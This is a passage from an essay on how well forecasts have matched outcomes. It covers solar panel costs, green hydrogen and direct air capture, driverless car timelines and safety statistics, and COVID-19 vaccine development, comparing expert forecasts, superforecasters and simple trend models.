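For solar panels, the corrected method gives a median price of about $0.15 a watt in 2030, with a 95% interval from about $0.02 to $1.13. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Without the correction, it would have been about 1%. The median forecast for 2023 was $0.30, and *From Sputnik to Starship* gives the actual price that year as $0.31. These two prices may not be in dollars of the same year, but a decade's inflation is small compared with the width of the interval.

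One weakness of the test is its use of hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Way and colleagues say that the costs of most technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation, so Farmer and Lafond's database also overrepresents successes. The results therefore show how well trends predict the costs of technologies that kept improving. Even these technologies tended to improve slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead.

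### Experts against simple models

Experts could in principle forecast costs better than a trend, because they know about new factories and laboratory results that past prices don't reflect. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests this for six energy technologies. It compares forecasts from formal expert surveys and from Wright's and Moore's laws with actual costs in 2019. Each forecast from the two laws used only data from before it was made.

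The formulas did better than the experts. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. But the formulas were also too pessimistic. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre, reports that both methods' median forecasts were above the actual cost in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues suspect that government support and market changes sped up progress across the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, and this one decade is weak evidence that formulas beat experts in general, as Meng and colleagues also warn.

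The experts' narrow ranges are a more worrying problem than their pessimism. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) say in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges. Experts are not always too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

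Social pressure may explain some of the caution in solar cost forecasts. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting that costs will fall 80% in ten years. Costs that fall 15% a year drop by about 80% over that period.

### Why the energy models expected so little

The 2,905 projections came from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Many of these models calculate the cheapest way to meet a climate target. Most already included Wright's law, but the modellers added limits that prevented it from having its full effect.

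In such a model, building more solar power makes it cheaper, and cheaper solar power leads the model to build more. Many of these models also assume perfect foresight, so they take into account the later savings from huge early purchases. Without limits, the cheapest solution may be to replace much of the world's energy system faster than anyone could manufacture the equipment. Modellers therefore capped how quickly solar power could grow. They also set floor costs, below which the price could never fall.

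Nobody knew what the right limits were, and the modellers chose badly. Actual costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums. Errors in either kind of limit also push results in the same direction, towards less solar power at a higher price, so averaging many models did not cancel them out. *The momentum of the solar energy transition*, a 2023 study, adds that some models used outdated prices or had no learning curve at all.

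Way and colleagues found that projected solar costs were consistently too high even when the projections assumed the strongest climate policies and the fastest innovation. Stronger government support than modellers assumed therefore cannot be the only reason for the errors. This weakens the modellers' defence that they publish projections, not forecasts. A projection describes what would follow from certain policy assumptions, which the modeller need not think likely. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* draws the same distinction, but adds that modellers who aim for realism are often wrong too.

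Gambhir defends floor costs better by arguing that prices might one day hit a real floor. Solar prices rose in early 2021 when polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, became scarce. Way and colleagues answer that they know of no empirical evidence for floors. Past prices do show none, but they wouldn't show a floor that hasn't been reached yet. Panels need glass, metal and labour, so their cost can't fall to zero. The modellers' mistake was to put the floor just below the current price and, when the price fell through it, to put the next one just below the new price.

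Forecasts have continued to underestimate the fall in solar costs. A review of 40 studies and 150 scenarios, described in pv magazine, found that a few had tracked the fall in the price of large solar plants from 2020 to 2022, but none anticipated the plunge when polysilicon became cheap again.

### How much solar power people build

Even an accurate formula for cost does not predict how much people will build. Way and colleagues forecast costs for a given amount of construction, but they do not try to forecast that amount.

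Simple extrapolation has a worse record here. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar power kept growing at its past rate, it could provide 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an IEA scenario, meant to favour renewables, in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2025, solar power supplied just over 8% of electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be too high by roughly a factor of ten. The IEA scenario looks too low, since solar power is already halfway to the 2050 figure. Farmer and Lafond offered their number as a rough trend, not a tested forecast, and exponential growth has to slow as a market fills.

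Growth in solar installations may have begun to slow. PV Tech reports that, by the figures of the industry association SolarPower Europe, yearly additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The association counts 664 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, which brought the world's total above 3,000 gigawatts. The IEA counts 605 gigawatts of new capacity that year.

Official projections of annual solar additions are now nearly flat. Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026) reports that the agency's latest forecast, from November 2026, is for 3,600 gigawatts from 2026 to 2031, or an average of 600 a year, the same as in 2025. Adding a large margin to correct for the IEA's frequent underestimates would have been a mistake for 2026. New solar installations in China fell by 55% in the first nine months of the year, after the government replaced fixed prices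 for solar electricity with compulsory auctions (Infobae, *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031*, 2026). The IEA expects additions of all renewables to fall by 11% in 2026, ending more than two decades of yearly records. A year earlier, it had already forecast a drop in solar additions for 2026 (TaiyangNews, *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*).

Recent prices may also make progress look faster than it is. The IEA calculates that more than 90% of Chinese makers of solar components are losing money and that over 70 companies have gone bankrupt since 2024. When manufacturers sell at a loss, prices fall further than production costs. Someone who fits Wright's law to those prices will attribute to learning some of the decline caused by the price war. Prices could also rise again as the weaker firms close.

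### Green hydrogen and direct air capture

After the 2010s, a forecaster might have concluded that experts underestimate clean technology in general. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides a test. In 2022, its 169 superforecasters and domain experts made forecasts about threats to humanity and related technologies. These technologies included green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from ordinary air. Many people hoped that both would become cheaper, as solar power had.

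Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the median forecasts for 2024 with the outcomes:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups were too optimistic on both questions, and the domain experts were further off. Their median forecast for direct air capture was 60 times too high. The same participants expected too little progress from AI, so they were not optimists about technology in general.

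Hydrogen differs from solar panels in ways that were noticeable in 2022. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen by splitting water takes roughly 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone costs $3, and a cheaper electrolyser, the machine that splits the water, would not reduce this cost. Electrolysers also had a short and erratic price history. When Way and colleagues tested Wright's law on past electrolyser data, the forecasts were less accurate than for solar power, wind or batteries. The forecast intervals were wide enough to allow for the larger errors, which is an advantage over a confident guess.

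A forecaster also has to decide what counts as experience. Building one type of electrolyser in one region might or might not make other types cheaper elsewhere. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 paper about electrolysers, shows that different reasonable assumptions about this lead to very different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

The direct air capture question was about quantity, which Wright's law does not predict. Solar panels had customers even when they were extremely expensive. One of their first uses was on the Vanguard I satellite in 1958, which could not be refueled. Few buyers have a comparable need for carbon dioxide from the air, so the direct air capture industry depends heavily on subsidies and voluntary purchases. Way and colleagues also point out that the cost of a related technology, capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground,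 has not fallen at all in 50 years of commercial use.

Across all 38 tournament questions resolved so far, individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules.

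A technology with almost no history has no cost trend to extend, so forecasters have to use judgment. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, recommends asking experts about the technology's design instead of its future cost. Sievert and colleagues published a method in 2024 in which experts rate how complex each component is and how much builders must adapt it to each site. The researchers then look up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. A solar panel scores well because factories can make millions of identical copies. When the researchers checked the method against the past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. But the experts could already have known how the costs of these well-known technologies had changed, so the method still needs a test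 on a technology whose costs nobody has seen.

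## Driverless cars: a breakthrough expected too soon

Forecasters have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic about driverless cars. In 2004, well-informed economists doubted that a computer could drive in traffic, but within a few years prototypes were doing it. Companies then promised numbers of driverless cars for about 2020 that none of them had reached by late 2026.

### Left turns and desert races

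The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor* that computers would take over tasks that people could write down as rules, but they thought driving was not one of these. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) quotes their example of a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. The turn depends on so many factors, they wrote, that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind it.

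Levy and Murnane drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. They reasoned that drivers can't state the rules they follow, so a programmer can't copy them. In a 2003 paper with David Autor, they had been more careful, writing only that nobody could do this "at present".

The first evidence seemed to support them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose self-driving vehicle crossed 142 miles of desert fastest, in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles set off on March 13, 2004, but none finished, and the best covered 7.5 miles (DARPA, 2014). In another race in October 2005, over 132 miles, five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit. A writer for Defense Industry Daily who reported the result had not expected to write that article before 2010.

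The desert had no oncoming traffic, so the race didn't refute Levy and Murnane. Better evidence against their view came in 2007, when six of 11 teams finished a DARPA course through a mock city with other moving vehicles, and in 2010, when Google revealed that it had been testing cars on public roads. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who admired Levy and Murnane's book, later used it to show how quickly computers had exceeded the limits that the best research had described.

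Susskind thinks economists went wrong by assuming that a machine must follow a human driver's rules, when it can follow different ones. Google's early cars compared their sensor readings with detailed maps that people had prepared by hand. Autor likened such a car to a train running on invisible tracks. Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody would ever write down what a truck driver knows, but engineers didn't need anyone to. But a company that depends on these maps has to map each new city before its cars can work there.

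### The promises for 2020

By the mid-2010s, carmakers and technology companies were announcing dates.

| Company and year of promise | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020 | Nissan sold driver-assistance systems that need an attentive driver |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
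| General Motors, 2017 | A large driverless taxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise charged for driverless rides from 2022, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the early 2020s, enough for a million trips a day | Waymo gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026 |
| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in 2025, with an employee in the car |

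The promises were wrong mainly about how many driverless cars there would be, and the record looks better on whether the technology would exist. In October 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in part of Phoenix. Someone who had predicted in 2015 that a driverless taxi would carry ordinary passengers by the end of 2020 would have been right.

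A company's announcement is also a poor guide to what its engineers believe, because an ambitious date attracts investment. The sociologist Karen Levy (2021), in *RoboTruckers*, notes that private investors put about $5 billion into self-driving companies in the second quarter of 2018, more than in the previous four years combined. But forecasters with less money at stake also made bold predictions. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, projected that driverless trucks could cut the demand for truck drivers in the United States and Europe by 50 to 70% by 2030. Levy expected a gradual change instead of a sudden one, partly because truckers also inspect their vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers.

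Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, was more cautious. In a *Boston Globe* report excerpted in *Avoiding Left Turns* (2017), he said that safe left turns would take another five to ten years to perfect, or until 2022 to 2027. He thought the hardest part was predicting what other people would do. Waymo's driverless rides in San Francisco began in 2022, at the early end of his range.

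### Why rare situations decide safety

Most driving is easy, so a prototype that handles it well can look nearly finished. But people crash so seldom that a car has to cope with very unusual events to match them. In 2013, American roads had about one death for every 92 million miles driven. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take about 7,000 years to cover that distance. Drivers reported a crash to the police about once every 526,000 miles, which is 4,000 times the length of the 2005 desert race.

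An invented example shows why the remaining work takes so long. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, such as a mattress falling off a truck, and each kind occurs once in 10 million miles. A car would then meet one about every 10,000 miles. Suppose also that engineers fix the car's response to each kind as soon as their test fleet has met it once.

| Test miles driven | Kinds of situation still unmet | Miles between unfamiliar situations |
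|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 million | 905 | 11,000 |
| 10 million | 368 | 27,000 |
| 50 million | 7 | 1.5 million |

A million miles of testing barely changes the result, even though the engineers have solved 95 problems. Real situations also differ in frequency, and the rarest would take even longer to find. A forecaster who extrapolated from the progress between 2004 and 2007 was relying on how well cars handled common situations, which is weak evidence of how well they would handle rare ones.

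### How many miles would show that a car is safe

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start with the simplest case, a fleet that never has a fatal crash. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. The fleet needs a distance so long that a car with the human death rate would get through it without a death only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *F*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

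*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *F*),

which is very close to 3/*F*. With 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

That calculation assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for less serious events and for stricter tests. All the figures in the table use 95% confidence, and the bottom row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

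| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, with no such event at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Between 2009 and 2015, when many of the promises for 2020 were being made, Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles, less than 0.5% of 275 million. Nobody could have known from road tests whether the cars were as safe as human drivers on the measure that mattered most, deaths.

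Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling rides. They recommended simulations, tests of particular situations, and pilot services under rules that regulators would revise as data came in. Lorenzo Strigini, a safety researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that the calculation uses accident-free distance as its only evidence and assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Miles driven before a change of software or city are therefore weaker evidence of the car's safety afterward.

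Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's cars have now driven over 200 million miles autonomously. After more than fifteen years, the leading company is therefore still short of RAND's easiest target for deaths. The human death rate includes every death in a crash, whoever caused it. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. If that death counts, extending the same formula to allow one death raises the target to about 435 million miles.

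Waymo does have enough miles for a useful comparison of injuries, but the national average is the wrong standard for city taxis because it includes motorcycles and rural highways. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reviewed the crash reports that companies file with the federal road safety agency. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in the county tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. About 80% of those reported in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious injury. By Waymo's own figures, its crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

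### From a working car to a common one

Even after a car can drive itself, its maker has to get permission to operate it, build it in large numbers, and introduce it in one city after another. Forecasters who looked only at driving skill tended to leave out the delays at each step.

Permission to operate can depend on things unrelated to how the car drives. Waymo still cannot pick up or drop off passengers at Los Angeles International Airport. An airport representative said in 2025 that this would wait for a new passenger train, which the *Los Angeles Times* reports will open in February 2027 at the earliest. Officials in San Diego have asked California for more control over where robotaxis may operate. States can also withdraw permission quickly. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Arizona banned the company from testing there. California suspended Cruise's driverless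 permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a woman whom another driver had knocked into its path.

The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) lists eight cities in Texas and Florida where Tesla's robotaxis run around the clock, while its cars in the San Francisco area still operate under supervision. California requires a separate permit for carrying passengers without a driver, so regulation may explain part of the difference.

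Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Bloomberg's estimates, which Herger (2026) reproduces in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, total at least 3,600 cars in September 2026, with over 1,200 in San Francisco and only dozens in some newer markets. Texas now publishes a register of the driverless vehicles each company may run. Tesla had 42 on it in late May and 1,302 by November 10, five more than Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). But a registered car may not be in use. In late November the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seaters without a steering wheel, but riders had seen only 518 of them, according to Hale (2026) in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*.

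The number of rides is therefore a better measure of how far the technology has spread. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, while growing from a few markets to 15, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Percentage growth has slowed. Weekly rides rose fivefold between May 2024 and April 2025, to 250,000. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports more than 400,000 in February 2026, so the next doubling took most of a year or longer.

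Expansion also depends on investors' willingness to keep funding losses. Waymo is part of a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October.

### Two forecasts for 2027 and 2030

In 2025, LEAP asked its panel what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. Only vehicles at Level 4 or above on the standard industry scale counted. A Level 4 car can drive itself without human help, but only in certain places or conditions. Panelists saw a baseline of 0.27%, calculated by dividing Waymo's roughly 36,000 rides a day by an estimated 13.6 million ride-hailing trips (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

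| | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 7.3% | 20% |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2.2% | 17.3% |

The two forecasts nearly agree about 2030 but differ by more than a factor of three about 2027. Mayland expected the share to double every year from 0.27% in 2024, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. In the other forecast, the share would have to triple every year to reach 7.3% in 2027, then grow by only about 40% a year to reach 20% in 2030.

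Mayland, who also works on LEAP, described his method in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He began with the wording of the question, checking what counted as ride-hailing and whether the definition of Level 4 was likely to change. He also noticed that the baseline covered only Waymo, which reports its rides fairly openly, while the final answer would include companies that might not. This was a reasonable worry, since Kothari could not tell whether the 10 million autonomous miles Tesla announced in December 2026 included trips with a supervisor.

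He then looked at how other technologies had spread. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off, and he judged that driverless taxis were near the beginning of the steep part. Waymo's figures and an analysis by Goldman Sachs suggested yearly doubling. He suspected that more optimistic forecasters had not allowed enough for factories, capital and regulation. He thought the cars' abilities would improve quickly, but that companies would be slow to take them from city to city.

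Before settling on his numbers, Mayland did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has turned out wrong and works out what probably caused the failure. He did this in both directions:

- **Too low.** Regulators might leave companies alone, and Elon Musk might manage to turn a large number of existing Teslas into driverless taxis almost overnight.
- **Too high.** A serious accident might provoke a regulatory backlash. A single year without growth would cost one doubling and cut his 2030 forecast from 17.3% to about 8.6%.

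The exercise does not produce a probability, but it shows that the forecast depends most on the assumed number of doublings. A small flaw in the baseline matters for the same reason. The baseline is labeled as the last quarter of 2024, but its Waymo rides are from April 2025. If the share doubled every year from that April, it would reach only about 10% by the middle of 2030.

So far, growth has been slower than either forecast implied. Waymo's 500,000 rides a week are about 71,000 a day, or 0.5% of 13.6 million. Mayland's path required about 1.1% in 2026. Waymo's figure is a minimum, and the headline of Herger's article suggests the company may be giving four million rides a month, which would be close to 1%. Tesla's rides would add to the total, but its total mileage is about a twentieth of Waymo's.

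For Mayland's forecast of an average 2.2% in 2027 to come true, driverless services would need to give about 2.1 million rides a week. The experts' forecast of 7.3% would require about 7 million. At 20 rides per car per day, roughly what Waymo's published figures imply, those totals would take about 15,000 and 50,000 cars. Tesla registered 285 Cybercabs in Texas on one day in November, so building enough cars may be possible. The companies would also need permission to use them and enough passengers to keep them busy.

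## COVID-19 vaccines: a record that proved a poor guide

Like driverless cars, new vaccines must pass safety tests and get official approval before the public can use them. Most forecasts for a COVID-19 vaccine were too late, whereas companies promised driverless cars too soon. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020. Less than eleven months later, on December 2, Britain authorized a vaccine that had succeeded in a large trial. There is a good record of when people expected a vaccine, because some were writing down their forecasts while Taleb and Ioannidis were arguing about forecasts of the epidemic.

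### Mumps, SARS and the four-year record

Vaccines usually take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, as Jacobson (2020) noted in *The race to create a coronavirus vaccine*. The fastest example people cited was the mumps vaccine, which took four years from the collection of virus samples to a licence in 1967, according to National Geographic. *A Snapshot of the Global Race for Vaccines Targeting SARS-CoV-2* reported that an Ebola vaccine had taken at least 15 years. Nobody had licensed a human vaccine against SARS or MERS, the two earlier coronavirus diseases that had caused deadly outbreaks.

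In March 2020, President Trump said that a vaccine could be ready in three to four months. Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, corrected him on camera and said it would take a year to 18 months. KVIA, a Texas television station, carried a report that people who had developed vaccines thought even this was too fast. Thompson (2020), in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, called Fauci's estimate rosy and compared it with the four-year record for developing a vaccine.

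### What 28 vaccine experts expected

Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020), in *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June and early July 2020. Most were Canadian academics, and half had worked on vaccines for 25 years or more. Each expert gave an earliest, most likely and latest date for three milestones. The table compares the median answers with the outcomes, using medians from Carnegie Mellon University's *McGill-CMU Study* (2020).

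| Milestone | Soonest | Likeliest | Latest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | November 2020 |
| Vaccine available to those at highest risk in the US or Canada | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | December 2020 |
| Vaccine available to the general public there | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April to May 2021 |

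All three milestones came before the median "soonest" date, but only by a month or two. The survey did not attach a probability to "soonest", so nobody can score the experts' calibration. The three misses are not independent, because an early trial result brought everything else forward. The experts were wrong mainly about when vaccination would begin. They expected about six months between the first vaccinations of people at high risk and vaccination for everyone, and it took four or five.

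They had expected faster development than the historical record suggested. Their most likely date for a publicly available vaccine was about 20 months after the genome was published, less than half the time the mumps vaccine took. Kane and colleagues had also warned that past experience might be misleading because the research effort was unprecedented.

In a 2022 follow-up, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues compared the experts' forecasts with those of about 2,000 members of the public. The public's median dates were close to the experts', but 38% of the public's answers correctly put general availability before the experts' soonest date. Some of these people thought a vaccine was already available, so they deserve little credit.

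### How a second panel changed its mind

*Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing* reports four monthly surveys that McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu ran from June to September 2020. Ten experts in vaccines and infectious disease and 11 trained forecasters from the top 1% of users on the Metaculus platform took part. Participants gave full probability distributions, which the researchers averaged with equal weights.

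| Survey | Event | Median | 80% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Approval in the US or EU | May 2021 | November 2020 to August 2022 | December 2020 |
| July | Approval in the US or EU | April 2021 | October 2020 to July 2022 | December 2020 |
| August | US emergency authorization | February 2021 | September 2020 to September 2022 | December 2020 |
| September | US emergency authorization | January 2021 | October 2020 to November 2021 | December 2020 |
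| August | Full US approval | July 2021 | December 2020 to October 2022 | August 2021 |
| September | Full US approval | October 2021 | January 2021 to March 2023 | August 2021 |

Every interval contains the outcome, though most are nearly two years wide. The medians for the first approval moved four months closer between June and September, but the question changed in August, so the shift was not entirely due to forecasters changing their minds.

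The panel was much further off about how well the vaccine would work. In June it gave only a 12% chance that any vaccine would show an efficacy of 70% or more by December 10. In August its median forecast for the efficacy of a vaccine authorized in an emergency was 50%, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine achieved 95%. The panel's forecasts of an early date may therefore partly reflect an expectation that politicians would rush a mediocre vaccine. McAndrew (2020) reported that the most likely month for emergency authorization was October 2020, just before the US presidential election. Any forecaster who chose an early date because they expected a rushed vaccine was partly right by accident.

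The trained forecasters scored slightly better than the experts on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The experts' combined forecast was better on the approval dates.

### Superforecasters and optimists

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock and Mellers's project, asked its superforecasters when the United States would have distributed enough doses for 25 million people. On May 25, 2020, they gave a 9% chance that this would happen by the end of March 2021 and a 37% chance that it would take until at least April 2022, Bloomberg Businessweek reported. The country reached that number in early February 2021.

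In late May 2020, Fauci said there was a "good chance" of having a vaccine by the end of the year. Law (2020), in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, quotes a superforecaster, Steve Roth, who found this unrealistic and expected one in mid-2021. Without resolution criteria, both could claim success, because Fauci was right if having a vaccine means that a regulator has authorized it, while Roth was closer if it means that an ordinary adult can get one.

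Saloni Dattani, then a doctoral student in psychiatric genetics, gave the early date the most weight. She wrote in UnHerd (2020) that she had been telling friends since May that regulators would probably authorize vaccines by the end of the year. In August she published a forecast that doses for 25 million Americans would be distributed by around February 2021, which was almost exactly right. In a July report, the consultancy McKinsey also expected authorization by the end of the year.

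But optimism alone was no sign of skill. The three to four months Trump had forecast passed without a vaccine. In July, Fortune (2020) reported that the maker of Oxford University's vaccine hoped to begin delivering hundreds of millions of doses by the end of September, but deliveries had not begun by then. Dattani's August forecast is more impressive than these because she gave detailed reasons for it and wrote it down before the trial results.

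### Why it took less than a year

The record did not reflect what the developers already knew. Research on SARS and MERS had shown that the best target for a vaccine was the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, and had identified which form of the protein to copy.

They also had a quick way to turn a genome into a vaccine. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries the instructions that cells follow to make a protein. An mRNA vaccine delivers instructions for the spike protein inside tiny droplets of fat. Cells then make the protein, which trains the immune system. To target a new virus, a manufacturer only has to change the instructions. Researchers began testing an mRNA rabies vaccine in people in 2013, and an approved drug for a nerve disease already used similar droplets. Stephen Hoge, Moderna's president, told BioPharma Dive that the sprint took ten months "but it took us a decade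 to be ready for it". Still, no regulator had approved an mRNA medicine by early 2020, so the technology was then a reason for doubt as well as hope.

Companies then overlapped the stages of testing. A company normally waits for the results of one stage before it pays for the next, because most candidates fail. Pfizer and BioNTech began their first human trial in April 2020 and their large trial in July, and received European authorization on December 21, eight months after the first trial began. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, an analysis of European approvals from 2012 to 2022, shows that the fastest vaccine for any other disease, one for meningitis B, took 27 months.

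High infection rates produced the trial data quickly. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have caught the disease. Suppose 20,000 people receive a placebo and the researchers need 150 cases among them. They wait three months if 0.25% of the group falls ill each month, but 15 months if only 0.05% does. In Pfizer's final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had fallen ill and eight in the vaccinated group, which was about the same size, so the efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. Fatal crashes are so rare that data on whether driverless cars prevent them accumulates much more slowly.

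Science News' *How COVID-19 vaccines were made so quickly without cutting corners* compares the waiting times for Pfizer's vaccine with those for other medicines:

| Stage | Other medicines | Pfizer's vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting volunteers | 813 days for 101 people (rabies mRNA vaccine) | Under 16 weeks for more than 43,000 people |
| Waiting for enough infections | 529 days (HPV vaccine) | 105 days |
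| Review by the US regulator | About 10 months (typical new drug) | 21 days |

Science News adds up the differences and gets 3.9 years, almost as long as the mumps record. But the sum counts some of the time twice, because Pfizer was still recruiting while it waited for infections. It also relies on a comparison with the small rabies trial, which nobody had been in a hurry to fill.

Finally, manufacturers made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government's Operation Warp Speed gave companies research money and large advance orders, so they could afford to throw the doses away if a trial failed. Making doses early nearly eliminated the wait between authorization and the first injections, though it did not speed up authorization itself. Workers at Pfizer's plant in Michigan were preparing shipments two days after the US authorization.

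### Wrong reference class, ignored conditions or bad luck

The historical record included both vaccines that were hard to make and vaccines that few people had tried hard to make. Work on SARS and MERS vaccines slowed when the outbreaks ended, so the lack of a vaccine was little evidence of how hard one would be to make. HIV should have worried forecasters more, because decades of well-funded work had produced no vaccine. But most COVID-19 patients clear the virus, and people with HIV do not. Dattani lists this difference among the reasons for optimism available in the spring of 2020, along with the virus's slow mutation, the record funding and the existing coronavirus vaccines for animals. The experts Jacobson consulted in April also saw nothing about the virus that would make a vaccine unusually difficult.

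A forecaster could have used emergencies as the reference class instead. *Fast Tracking—Vaccine Safety, Efficacy, and Lessons Learned* notes that the polio vaccine went from large trials to a licence in one year. But Jonas Salk had already spent years developing it, and HIV, also an emergency, still has no vaccine. The class therefore had few members, and their outcomes ranged from a licence within a year of large trials to no vaccine at all. It would have justified a wide interval that included 2020, but not a confident forecast of an early date.

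Forecasters did allow for the changed conditions, but not enough. The clearest evidence is how long they expected vaccinations to take. In July 2020, the median forecasts of McAndrew's panel were April 2021 for approval and September 2021 for the vaccination of 100,000 people. The two medians are five months apart, even though 100,000 is little more than twice the number of people in Pfizer's trial and governments were already paying for doses in advance. American hospitals vaccinated more than 100,000 people within about a week of the first injections. Luck in the trials cannot explain this error unless the panel took "approved" to exclude emergency use.

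Luck did matter for the date of authorization. Kane's experts gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would find no benefit. Three vaccines were in large trials at the time, and if each had independently had that chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would have been about 6%. The real risk was higher, because candidates that share a target can fail together. Using mRNA did not guarantee success either. CureVac, the company behind the rabies vaccine, had disappointing early results from its mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 in 2021.

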